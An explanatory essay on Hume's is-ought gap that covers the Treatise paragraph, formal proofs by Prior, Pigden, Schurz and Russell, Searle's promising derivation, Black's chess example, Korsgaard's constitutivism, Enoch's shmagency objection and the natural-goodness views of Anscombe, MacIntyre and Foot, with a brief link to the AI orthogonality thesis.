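# Hume's is-ought gap and why capability does not settle an AI's values

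## What did Hume say about "is" and "ought", and can it be proved?

In moral philosophy, the is-ought gap is the problem of how to reason from statements about how things are to statements about what people should do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) raised it in 1740, in one paragraph of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Philosophers still disagree about what he meant and whether he was right. Writers on AI safety also cite the paragraph in support of the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

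An is-statement describes how things are, were or would be, while an ought-statement concerns what someone should do or what should be the case. In everyday talk, people often move straight from the first to the second, as in "The baby next door is asleep, so you ought to turn the music down." But someone could accept that the baby is asleep and that the music will wake it, and still reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. The conclusion requires an unstated premise, such as "you ought not to wake sleeping babies for the sake of a song". Philosophers call a premise that links facts to oughts a bridge principle. Hume's law is the thesis that no ought-statement follows from is-statements alone.

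### The paragraph in the Treatise

The paragraph comes at the end of a section titled *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (text from Hume Texts Online). Hume adds an observation that he says may be "of some importance". In every moral system he has met, the author first reasons in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making remarks about human affairs. Then suddenly every sentence uses "ought" or "ought not" instead of "is". Hume writes that the change is imperceptible but "of the last consequence", which then meant "of the greatest importance".

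Hume's next sentence is widely disputed. He says that because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", authors should point it out and explain it. They should also explain how this relation can be deduced from entirely different ones, which "seems altogether inconceivable". He says authors rarely take this precaution, so he recommends it to his readers. He predicts that it would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality" ("vulgar" meaning common or current) and show that the distinction between vice and virtue does not rest merely on relations between objects, and that reason does not perceive it.

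Hume was arguing against the moral rationalists, who held that reason discovers right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* names Samuel Clarke among them. They believed in "eternal fitnesses and unfitnesses of things", the same for every rational being and binding even on God, and some hoped to make ethics as certain as geometry. Earlier in the section, Hume argues against them with two examples. In the first, a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it as a murderer does to the father he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. The second is a wilful murder. If you examine it from every side, you find motives, passions and thoughts, but you don't find the vice until you look within yourself and notice that you disapprove.

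Charles Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought: Logic, Promises and the Duke of Wellington* explains well what the is-ought paragraph adds to Hume's argument. To prove morality as one proves geometry, you need moral truths that are either self-evident or deducible from other truths that are. Hume thinks he has ruled out self-evident moral truths by the end of the section. The is-ought paragraph rules out the remaining possibility, which Locke, Hobbes and Spinoza had all suggested, that morality can be deduced from truths that are not themselves moral.

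Hume used neither of the popular names for the idea, "Hume's guillotine" and "Hume's law". *Ought and Is* (2013), an essay on philosophical folklore, traces "Hume's guillotine" to the philosopher Max Black in the 1960s. Its author found no source for "Hume's law" and guessed that it was more recent. It can't be much more recent, because the economist Amartya Sen published a paper called *Hume's Law and Hare's Rule* in 1966, two years after Black's paper on the gap. The Hare in the title is the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who endorsed the thesis and used the name "Hume's law".

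### A separate claim about motives

People often confuse Hume's law with his separate claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He argues for that claim in Book 2 of the Treatise, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (also at Hume Texts Online). He thinks people reason either by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or by tracing causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Learning that one thing causes another does not move you to act if you care about neither. This is why Hume calls reason the "slave of the passions". On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger makes no error of reason, because a passion is not a copy of anything and so cannot be a false copy. A person acting on a passion can be mistaken only by believing in an object that does not exist or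 by choosing means that will not work.

Philosophers now use "Humean theory of motivation" to mean the view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. This view concerns what causes action, while Hume's law concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, so you can hold either without the other. A woman might follow a flawless proof that she ought to give to charity and still give nothing. And even if some belief could move people to act without a desire, that wouldn't make any ought-statement deducible from facts.

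Hume does use the claim about motives against the rationalists. He argues that morals do not come from reason, because morals influence what people do and reason alone cannot. Pigden, in a 2011 magazine article also titled *Hume on Is and Ought*, calls this argument invalid, because moral beliefs may influence people only with the help of desires they already have. If he is right, this argument against rationalism fails, but Hume's law is unaffected.

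### Prohibition, challenge or point of logic

Until the middle of the twentieth century, nearly everyone read the paragraph as ruling out any inference from "is" to "ought". Hsueh Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, dates the change to 1959, when Alasdair MacIntyre argued that this could not be right because Hume makes such inferences himself. For instance, Hume classes the "monkish virtues" (celibacy, fasting, self-denial and the like) as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to everyone else. On the rival reading, Hume is only demanding an explanation of such inferences, and he later gives one. His wording supports this reading, since he writes that the deduction "seems" inconceivable and that a reason "should be given".

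His explanation draws on human feeling, and his account of promises is the best example. In *Of the obligation of promises* (Hume Texts Online) he imagines two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. Each of us would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other, so we both lose our harvests. People therefore invent a form of words, "I promise", and anyone who uses it and then breaks his word can expect nobody to trust him again. At first people keep their promises out of self-interest. Later they also develop a moral feeling about doing so, with some help from education and politicians. Hume thinks this feeling makes the obligation moral, since he holds that when the neglect of an action displeases people in a certain way, they "lie under an obligation to perform it".

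Pigden sets this out as a deduction. As a matter of fact, the breaking of promises displeases informed and impartial observers. By definition, people ought to do whatever it would displease such observers to see them neglect. So people ought, on the whole, to keep their promises. Here is an ought that Hume gets from facts about feelings plus a definition. (Pigden thinks the definition is false, because informed observers could disapprove when someone fails to do a thing that nobody ought to do.)

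Those who favour the prohibition have replies. Qu reads Hume's polite wording as irony, and points out that Hume issues the same sort of challenge to anyone who thinks reasoning can justify expecting the future to resemble the past, a challenge he plainly believes nobody can meet. Defenders can also reply that Hume expects his point to "subvert" the common systems of morality, which merely asking for a missing step would not do. Qu argues that Hume's case against the monkish virtues rests on an unstated premise, which Qu counts as moral, that traits harmful and disagreeable to everyone are vices. Qu's own version of the law is stronger than the usual one because it excludes probable arguments from is to ought as well as strict deductions.

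The prohibition also seems to conflict with the paragraph just before the famous one, where Hume seems to equate calling an action vicious with reporting a feeling of blame. A report of a feeling is an is-statement. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Naturalism in Hume's Treatise*, Nicholas Sturgeon (2001) argues that the gap depends on this equation rather than conflicting with it.

Pigden reads Hume as making a point only about logic. Hume gives no argument for his claim that the deduction is inconceivable, which makes sense if he was relying on a principle his readers already accepted. They did accept that a valid conclusion contains no matter that its premises lack, and Colin Drummond, who taught Hume logic at Edinburgh, said so in his lectures. This reading probably makes Hume most consistent, since he can then rule out deducing "ought" from "is" by logic alone and still define virtue in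 terms of feelings. Its weakness is that he may have used "deduction" more loosely than a modern logician would. Qu notes that Hume would count "today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is Wednesday" as a demonstration, though that inference depends on the meanings of the words.

### Three kinds of autonomy

Pigden explains the difference with an example. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is a good argument because of what "bachelor" means, not because of its form. "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form and is a bad argument. Adding the premise "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition, makes the Fritz argument valid by form alone.

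Applying this to morals splits Hume's law into two theses. Logical autonomy is the thesis that moral conclusions cannot be drawn from non-moral premises by logic alone. Semantic autonomy is the thesis that they cannot be drawn even with the help of definitions. Semantic autonomy implies logical autonomy, but the reverse does not hold, because there might be a moral counterpart of "no bachelor has a wife". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore denied that "good" has a definition that would provide one. If John Searle's 1964 attempt to derive an "ought" from the fact of a promise works, it is a counterexample only to semantic autonomy.

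Ontological autonomy is the thesis that moral properties are not identical with any natural properties. It could be false even if semantic autonomy, which is a thesis about words, were true. Similarly, water is H₂O, even though no definition would have told a medieval chemist that.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that even logical autonomy is false when stated simply. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, reduces Prior's case to two arguments.

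- Argument A: Tea-drinking is common in England. So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Argument B: Tea-drinking is not common in England. But either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. If a statement is true, then either it or any other statement is true, and if one of two alternatives fails, the other must hold. If the either/or sentence is moral, argument A derives a moral statement from a plain fact about tea, so the law is false. If it isn't moral, argument B derives a conclusion about what ought to happen from only non-moral premises, so the law is false again. The arguments use only the logic of "or" and "not", so they don't depend on definitions or on the nature of promises.

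Still, the "ought" in argument A makes no difference to its validity. If you replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", the argument is as valid as before. Pigden's 1989 repair of Hume's claim proves that this holds generally. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, you can swap it for any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. So you cannot derive an "ought" that matters to the argument's validity from premises that have none. Argument B is no exception, because its premises already contain an "ought".

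The theorem covers only non-logical words, so Pigden has to deny that "ought" belongs to logic the way "not" and "all" do. But logicians have built systems, called deontic logics, in which it does. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021), objects that people who argue about Hume's law have a wider idea of "following" than Pigden allows. For example, everyone would agree that "possibly it is raining" follows from "it is raining".

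Gerhard Schurz's proof, set out in a 1997 book, treats "ought" as a logical operator. He shows that if a conclusion follows from premises with no ought in them, whatever stands inside the ought in that conclusion can be replaced. In Pigden's illustration, if you could derive a conclusion that included "we ought to smite the godless" from such premises, you could just as well derive a matching conclusion with "we ought to smite the godly", or with "we ought not to smite the godless". So no such argument could show that you ought to do one thing rather than another. The proof requires a logic with no bridge principles among its axioms. It also requires deciding beforehand which words are normative, and as Russell points out, that is often what is in dispute.

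### Russell's shifting ideals

Russell looks at what makes a statement true instead of using the list. She uses the standard apparatus of deontic logic, which starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world is a complete way things might be, and one of them is the actual world. At least one counts as ideal ("superb" is her word). "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every ideal world. An ordinary description is true when it fits the actual world. A model is a full specification of the worlds, what happens in them and which ones are ideal.

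In a model with just two worlds, Ann keeps the money she borrowed in the actual world and repays it in the other. If the repaying world is the only ideal one, "Ann ought to repay" is true, because she repays in every ideal world. If the actual world is the only ideal one instead, and everything that happens in both worlds stays the same, "Ann ought to repay" is false, because she repays in no ideal world. "Ann has not repaid" is true in both cases, because it depends only on what happens in the actual world.

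Russell calls this kind of change an S-shift. A statement is normative if it is true in some model and false in some S-shift of that model, and descriptive otherwise. Suppose an argument's premises are descriptive and true in a model, and some S-shift of that model makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the shift because they are descriptive. The shifted model then has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

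She and Greg Restall had tried an earlier version of the idea in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010). There, a statement counted as normative only if every model in which it was true had a variation in which it was false. Prior's either/or sentence then came out as neither normative nor descriptive, so neither of his arguments worked. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out a problem with this. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is logically the same as "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", so it also came out as neither, as did "Every citizen ought to vote" and "No student may cheat". A law that does not cover such sentences leaves out most of what people wanted it to cover. Vranas also gave a counterexample. What is necessary holds in every world, including every ideal one, so "necessary" entails "obligatory".

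In the 2021 paper, a sentence counts as normative if it has even one breakable model, so the voting sentences are normative after all. But so is Prior's either/or sentence, and argument A is still valid, so the law needs an exception. Russell motivates hers with a case from George Mavrodes (1964). Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, then from the fact that Ann cannot be in Leeds and Lagos at once, it follows that it is not the case that she ought to be. This argument has a factual premise and a conclusion about obligation. It works because if Ann is in both cities at once in no possible world, she is in both in no ideal world either, whichever worlds you choose as ideal.

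This gives a theorem with an "unless" clause: if the premises are descriptive and the conclusion is normative, the conclusion does not follow unless it is true in every S-shift of every model of the premises. Argument A meets the "unless" condition because, once tea-drinking is common in England, no change of ideals can make the either/or sentence false. Argument B does not need the clause because its premises, taken together, are already normative. If we count as ideal a world in which New Zealanders live unharmed, the premises are no longer all true.

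The clause weakens the theorem considerably. S-shifts never affect descriptive premises, so an argument from such premises satisfies the clause exactly when it is valid. You therefore can't use the theorem to rule out arguments in advance. It does show that descriptive premises can entail an ought only if that ought would hold whatever the ideals were, and such an ought doesn't help anyone decide which ideals to have.

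### Why the proofs are neutral about moral truth

Many philosophers have taken Hume's law as evidence for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are not true or false but express feelings or commands. Russell's work makes this hard to maintain, because she proves the same kind of barrier elsewhere. No statement about the future follows from statements about the past, and no universal statement follows from particular ones, again with suitable exceptions. Prior's trick also works against these barriers, as in "Moore was an Apostle, so either he was an Apostle or a climate catastrophe is coming", and the same repair works here too. Swapping one possible future for another can make a prediction false while statements about the past stay true. Adding more spies to a model can make "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" false, but not "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia".

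Nobody concludes from this that "all ravens are black" merely expresses a feeling, or that a weather forecast is a command. Pigden argues in his review of Russell's 2023 book that the barrier exists for essentially the same reasons in each case, so it supports non-cognitivism about morals no more than non-cognitivism about ravens. He also rejects the subtler argument that we should believe non-cognitivism because it best explains Hume's law. If moral judgments were exclamations, they wouldn't follow from facts, but the principle that you can't get out of an argument what you haven't put in explains the law by itself, and more simply.

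The proofs do not support the opposite side either. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, is compatible with Hume's law, and so is its denial. The common view that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones is also compatible with it. Someone who holds this view believes that if certain facts hold, then Ann ought to repay, and may also believe that this is necessarily so. But that "if … then" is not a truth of logic, and Russell's models, in which any non-empty set of worlds may count as ideal, include only the connections between facts and ideals that logic supplies. An ethical naturalist, who thinks that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, can therefore accept the theorem and look for the connection outside logic.

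## Can promising, wanting or acting commit someone to an ought?

Logic alone can't derive from facts an ought that would help anyone decide what to do, so philosophers who want to derive one need something more. Some look for it in what people do. Someone who makes a promise seems to commit herself to an ought, and perhaps so does someone who sets herself an aim, or who acts at all.

### Jones's five dollars

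The best-known attempt starts from a fact about some words. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, goes from there to an ought in five steps:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. In doing so, Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. He thereby put himself under an obligation to pay it.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

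Searle connects the steps with added premises, and holds that none of them is moral. To get from 1 to 2, he adds that in English anyone who utters those words under certain conditions makes a promise, and that those conditions hold. Jones is serious, for example, and is not drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play. Step 3 follows because to promise is, by definition, to put oneself under an obligation, which Searle thinks is how a promise differs from a mere statement of intention. The last two steps rest on two more claims that he takes to be true by definition. If you have put yourself under an obligation then, other things being equal, you are under it, and if you are under an obligation to do something then, other things being equal, you ought to do it. So he needs one more premise, that other things are equal. He concludes that Jones ought to pay regardless of what he wants, not just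 if he wants Smith to trust him again.

Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar argument in her 1958 paper *On Brute Facts*. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, then in normal circumstances I owe him money. Among people who buy and sell, the debt consists in those facts and is not a further event. Anscombe called the facts "brute" relative to the debt. She added that nobody could list every exception in advance, such as when the exchange is a scene in an amateur film.

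Searle draws his own distinction between brute and institutional facts. It is a brute fact that Jones is tall, but an institutional fact that he is married, because nobody could marry without rules about what counts as marrying. Jedynak's *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (1967), a survey of the debate from the time, explains that for Searle some rules only regulate what people would do anyway, while constitutive rules create institutions such as money, marriage or promising. Searle thinks that within such an institution you can derive an ought from facts.

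A natural objection is that Searle has assumed, without saying so, the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that he does rely on this principle, but that it is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides". He thinks it seems substantial only because people confuse it with the claim that we ought to have an institution of promising, which is a real question that we ask from outside the institution. Anyone who recognises something as a promise within the institution already grants that, other things being equal, the person who made it ought to keep it.

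### When other things are not equal

James and Judith Thomson replied in the same year with *How Not to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. They pointed out, as Jedynak reports, that "other things are equal" has two meanings. It could mean that nobody knows of a reason why Jones shouldn't pay. That is a plain fact, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because there may be a reason nobody has thought of. Or it could mean that no such reason exists. The conclusion then follows, but the premise is now a moral one, because accepting it means deciding, for instance, that a starving relative has no better claim to the five dollars. The Thomsons give the example of a ring that looks like gold, weighs what gold weighs, carries a hallmark and came from a jeweller. This evidence entitles you to call the ring gold, but it doesn't follow that it is gold.

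Searle's original paper already answers this objection. If the "other things being equal" clause is a moral one, he can move it from the premises to the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". That is still an ought, and Pigden agrees. The new conclusion is conditional, but so are many moral claims. "You ought to obey the sovereign" only means that if the sovereign commands something, you ought to do it, and people have fought wars over that claim. Searle seems to have the stronger argument here.

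A more recent objection concerns promises about things that don't exist. Suppose Tom believes that you have lost your wallet and promises to find it, but you have never owned one. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, argues that Tom has made a promise he cannot keep, but that it is false that he ought to find your lost wallet. He never had that obligation, so no weightier duty overrides it. This refutes the claim that every promise creates an obligation to do the thing promised. It does little harm to the case of Jones, because Smith and the money are real, and Searle could add a factual premise that they exist.

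Critics also doubt that the premises are purely factual. Giarolo (2013), in *É possível derivar dever ser de ser?*, argues that "promise" is already a normative word, so Searle's premises contain an ought from step 2 onwards. Searle had considered this objection. He replies that if step 2 is normative, he has crossed the gap even earlier than he claimed, because step 2 follows from facts about what Jones uttered and in what circumstances. Tsohatzidis uses Searle's later work to challenge this reply. Searle came to think that every institutional fact brings rights and obligations, and that uttering a sentence of English is an institutional fact, which would make even step 1 normative.

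Searle could start further back, with only the sounds Jones made and facts about how English speakers use such sounds, as he mentions in 1964. Those premises do look purely factual. But he would then have to get from the fact that a community treats certain sounds as creating an obligation to the conclusion that Jones really has one.

### The rules of promising and the rules of duelling

R. M. Hare, in *The Promising Game* (1964), denied that Searle could take this last step. The facts show only that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay. To reach "Jones ought to pay" you need the further premise that people ought to follow those rules. That is a moral principle, and someone could reject it while knowing what a promise is.

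Pigden, who thinks Hare was right about this, gives the real example of William Godwin, an English radical who argued in 1793 that a promise makes no difference to what you ought to do. If the thing you promised is right, you ought to do it anyway, and if it is wrong, you ought not to do it. Godwin thought very few actions were neither right nor wrong. Most people find his view eccentric, but he was not confused about the word "promise" in the way that someone who wondered whether triangles had three sides would be confused about the word "triangle".

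Part of the trouble is that "ought" has two uses, as the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright pointed out about normative language generally. In Giarolo's example, a man who tells you "You may park in front of my house" might be giving you permission or describing the local parking rules. In the second case, what he says is true or false. "Jones ought to pay" can also describe what the rules of promising require, and in that sense it is an is-statement that Godwin could readily accept.

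Pigden strengthens the point with duelling, a practice whose rules most of us no longer accept. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Catholicism, and refused to apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel. Among gentlemen, a valid challenge obliged the man who received it to apologise or fight. By Searle's reasoning, it follows that Winchilsea ought to have apologised or fought. But many people at the time thought duelling barbaric. They could agree about what the code required of Winchilsea and still deny that he had any duty to take part in an attempted killing. If the derivation fails for duels, it also fails for promises, and we overlook this only because we approve of promising.

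Searle replied in 1969 that the cases differ. He said the idea of an obligation is essentially contractual, so nobody can be under one without having accepted it in some way. Jones did, but Winchilsea never agreed to be challenged. Pigden answers that this doesn't fit how people have used the concept. In Greek legend, Orestes was obliged to avenge his father, whom his mother had murdered, and obliged not to kill his mother, though he had consented to neither obligation. Hume similarly observed that in most countries subjects believed they were born owing obedience to their prince. These people may have been wrong about their obligations, but they weren't misusing the word. Even if Searle is right that only consent can create an obligation, someone still has to show that it does create one, which Godwin denied.

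Aydemir (2025), in *The Ups and Downs of Searle's Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, tries to rescue the derivation with the Background, a notion from Searle's later philosophy that covers roughly the abilities and habits people rely on when they speak but don't state. Shared habits could well explain why hardly anyone notices a step between promising and owing, but they don't show that the step is sound. Godwin grew up with the same habits and rejected it. Answering him requires saying what is good about promising, the question Searle set aside as external. Hume's account of promises was one attempt to answer that question.

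### The chess player

Max Black, who gave "Hume's guillotine" its name, published a simpler counterexample in the same year as Searle and independently of him. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik. The only way to do so is to move the queen. Therefore Fischer should move the queen.

Black uses "wants" to mean that Fischer is actively looking for the steps that will lead to checkmate, not that he merely wishes or longs for it. This is a fact about Fischer, and the second premise is a fact about the board. Black allows that someone could state both premises and then decline to give any advice, so a gap remains between accepting the argument and giving advice. But anyone who does advise Fischer and accepts the premises has to tell him to move the queen.

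But this "should" depends on the aim. If Fischer were playing a child and wanted the game to last, he should leave the queen where it is, even though the position is the same. Suppose a man wants to poison his aunt, and arsenic is the only poison in the house. In one sense he should use the arsenic, but this means only that he needs it to achieve his aim. Black can derive this kind of "should" from facts because it states a fact about means and ends. In the sense that settles what to do, the man should not use the arsenic, and no fact about what he wants changes that.

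Giarolo objects that the second premise really means "If Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik, he should move the queen", so Black's premises already contain a "should". That is not quite what the premise means, because a position can have only one mating move whatever anyone should do. But Giarolo is right that the argument lacks a bridge principle, perhaps that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends. Because of cases like the poisoner's, many philosophers accept only the weaker principle that you ought either to take the means or to give up the end. It doesn't follow from that principle that Fischer should move the queen, since he could give up trying to mate Botvinnik instead.

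M. F. Cohen's 1965 reply to Black was less successful. According to Jedynak, Cohen argued that a should-statement encourages someone to act and is therefore neither true nor false, so it cannot follow from anything. But a should-statement can be false, as when a chess commentator mistakenly says that Fischer should have moved the queen.

Whether Black's example is relevant to Hume depends on which oughts Hume's law covers. In *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Stove argues that Hume's thesis was about ethical conclusions, and that Black misread it as saying that only statements of fact can follow from facts. If Stove is right, advice about moving a chess queen is irrelevant. Even if the law covers every ought, the example is a counterexample only if its "should" does more than describe a means to an end.

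Black also offered a moral example: doing act A will cause pain and otherwise have the same consequences as not doing it, therefore A ought not to be done. Giarolo answers that this needs the extra premise that causing pain is wrong. The weaker premise that causing pain for nothing is wrong would be enough, and almost everyone believes it. But wide agreement with a premise does not make an argument valid without it.

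### From valuing something to valuing everyone

Fischer can lose interest in chess, and Jones didn't have to promise anything. An ought would be harder to escape if it depended on something no agent could give up. Immanuel Kant looked for the basis of morality in rational agency. Some of his modern followers, called Kantian constructivists, hold that moral truths are whatever we commit ourselves to when we reason about what to do. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) presents the most ambitious version of this view.

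Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from their impulses. If you feel like walking out of your job, you can ask whether the feeling gives you a reason to leave, and you can't act on it deliberately until you treat it as one. What you treat as a reason depends on how you think of yourself, for example as somebody's mother, a teacher or a Catholic. Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities. You could stop caring about any one of them, but not about all of them, because then you would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. You need them only because you are a reflective creature who cannot act without reasons, and being such a creature is what she means by your humanity. So when you take being a teacher to give you reasons, you are already treating your humanity as something that matters. Korsgaard concludes that if you value anything, you must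 value your own humanity.

She moves from your own humanity to everyone's by arguing that reasons cannot be private, borrowing from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language only one person could understand. Imagine that you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear his words as mere noise. You realise that you would not only dislike it but resent it, because you would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. That means you take your humanity to give other people reasons, so you have to admit that the stranger's humanity gives you a reason to stop.

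Korsgaard argues that Tom cannot consistently value his stamp collection and deny that humanity has value. Even if every step of her argument works, it does not deduce an ought from an is, because "Tom values his stamp collection" does not entail "humanity has value". Similarly, Tom's belief that it's raining commits him to believing that the streets are wet, but they may be dry. Her argument is therefore consistent with Hume's law. It tries to show that anyone who acts has already accepted a moral premise, whether they know it or not.

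The second stage is the weaker one. An egoist can agree that the stranger's pain gives the stranger a reason to avoid it, just as his own pain gives him a reason, and can discuss these reasons with the stranger in a common language, without having to accept that the stranger's reasons are also reasons for him. G. A. Cohen challenged the first stage with the example of a Mafioso whose practical identity is built on strength and a code of honour, and who therefore seems to have obligations of exactly the same kind as the teacher's. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, but said that if he kept reflecting he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. Her answer depends on the argument about humanity, so it will not persuade anyone who already doubts that argument.

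J. David Velleman asks for less. In his view, every agent aims to make sense to himself. Someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think what he is doing there will stop until he remembers. For Velleman, reasons for doing something are considerations that would make doing it intelligible to the agent. As Phil Clark describes his strategy, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and only then how it supports morality. People who have to make sense of themselves and of one another do better with stable, shared ways of living, and Velleman thinks these tend to become moral ones. This supports morality but falls short of proof, since a consistent villain might also make perfect sense to himself.

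### Agents and "shmagents"

Constitutivists such as Velleman and Korsgaard, especially in her later work, hold that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. Korsgaard compares acting to building a house. Giving shelter is part of what a house is for, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and you don't need a separate moral premise to say so. If acting also has a built-in aim, you can judge actions by how well they achieve it.

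David Enoch objected to Korsgaard's constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose she is right that nobody counts as an agent without the aim she says agents have. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is content to be a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without that aim. If he has a reason to be an agent instead, then at least one reason does not come from what agency is, and constitutivism is incomplete. If he has no such reason, it's hard to see why the norms of agency should matter to him. In the same way, the rules of chess give you a reason to protect your king only if you have some reason to play chess.

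The usual reply is that you can't opt out of agency the way you can opt out of chess. If you quit a chess game, whatever you do instead is still an action. Even asking whether to be an agent is deliberation, which only agents do. So a shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already one, and if he doesn't ask, nobody owes him an answer.

Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), where he compares his challenge with scepticism about knowledge. You may be able to show that a sceptic contradicts himself when he argues that arguments prove nothing, but that doesn't explain why arguments are any good. Enoch also thinks it doesn't help that agency is inescapable. If you found yourself in a chess game that you could never leave, you might still wonder why you should try to win. Being unable to give up an aim is a fact about you, and Enoch thinks it takes you no closer to an ought than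 having the aim does.

Paakkunainen (2018) argues differently from those who appeal to inescapability. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, she argues that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right. Creatures that feel pain have reasons to avoid it, even if nobody has a reason to be such a creature. She removes Enoch's assumption that constitutivists must first justify being an agent, but they still have to explain why an aim that agents cannot lack gives them a reason when an aim like the poisoner's does not.

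Hare and Enoch both grant that an activity has rules and ask why anyone should take part in it. Godwin could ask this about promising from outside the institution, which he weighed against other reasons, such as justice. His opponents could answer on the same terms by pointing out how useful promises are. But nobody can stand outside agency and weigh reasons for and against it, so there is no neutral position from which to settle Enoch's question.

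The appeal to inescapability helps constitutivists only with features of agency that a creature needs in order to deliberate at all. It seems easy to imagine something that plans, compares options and asks for reasons but doesn't value anyone's humanity. Korsgaard could deny that it is an agent, but then it would be deliberating without being an agent, which the appeal to inescapability was supposed to rule out.

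## Can facts about human nature, welfare or moral language supply an ought?

Even if agency alone commits nobody to a moral ought, facts about human beings might. People are animals with needs, they can live well or badly, and they use words like "cruel", which seem to both describe and judge. Philosophers who start from these facts mostly accept logical autonomy. Some deny semantic autonomy, because they think we can use definitions to derive oughts from facts. Others deny only ontological autonomy, because they think moral properties are natural properties.

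### An "ought" without a lawgiver

Anscombe's argument about the grocer's bill was part of a larger attack on the moral vocabulary of her time. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she begins with everyday uses of "ought" and "needs". You ought to oil a machine because it runs badly without oil. A plant needs a certain environment because it won't flourish in any other. Someone who doesn't care about the plant can ignore this need, but the plant still has it. Anscombe sees nothing suspicious in this step from "is" to "needs".

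Anscombe thinks the moral "ought" differs from the ordinary one because it suggests a verdict, as if a court had found someone guilty. She traces this to Christianity, which took from the Torah the idea that ethics is a divine law, so that "ought" came to mean something like "the law requires you to". Many people later stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the word and its force. Anscombe compares this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still calls people "criminal" with a special feeling. In her view, Hume was right that nobody can infer this "ought" from facts, but only because it no longer expresses any idea and so can't be inferred from anything. She would drop it and ask instead whether an act is unjust or untruthful.

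So Anscombe accepts Hume's law for the moral "ought" and denies it for words like "needs" and "owes". Her history of the moral "ought" doesn't prove that it is empty, since a word can outlast the belief behind it and gain a new use. People who have never believed in a divine lawgiver still argue about what is wrong, give reasons and change their minds. But her alternative doesn't depend on the history. If we could say what a human being needs to live well, as we can for a plant, we might not miss the moral "ought".

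### Watches and wolves

MacIntyre tells a similar history in *After Virtue* (1981) and adds an argument about words for things with a function. If a watch keeps bad time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. This follows because a watch is by definition something for telling the time, and nobody could understand the word without knowing roughly what a good watch does. The argument counts against semantic autonomy but not logical autonomy, because the inference depends on the definition.

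MacIntyre thinks that "human being" once worked the same way. For Aristotle and his medieval followers, a person was a member of a family, a citizen, a soldier or a servant of God, and each role had its standards. Modern people think of themselves first as individuals who can accept or refuse a role, so for them the inference no longer works.

However, this kind of "good", like the "should" in the poisoner case, doesn't always give anyone a reason to act. It is also much less clear what a human being is for than what a watch is for, because people make watches for a purpose.

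Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson think there are standards for living things even though nobody designed them. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, starts from sentences like "cats have four legs". Such a sentence describes the species, not every cat or the average cat, and he thinks it can be true even if most members of the species don't fit it. We rely on sentences like this whenever we describe a living thing. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth in a human being, so you can't tell which you are looking at without knowing what kind of creature it is. These sentences also give us a standard for judging individuals, by which a cat with three legs has a defect.

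In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot applies this to people. The features that matter are those that play a part in the life of the species. Levy (2009) explains that a slow deer is defective even on a day when a hunter's trap catches a faster one. A honeybee that does not dance is also defective, as is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt, even if neither suffers for it.

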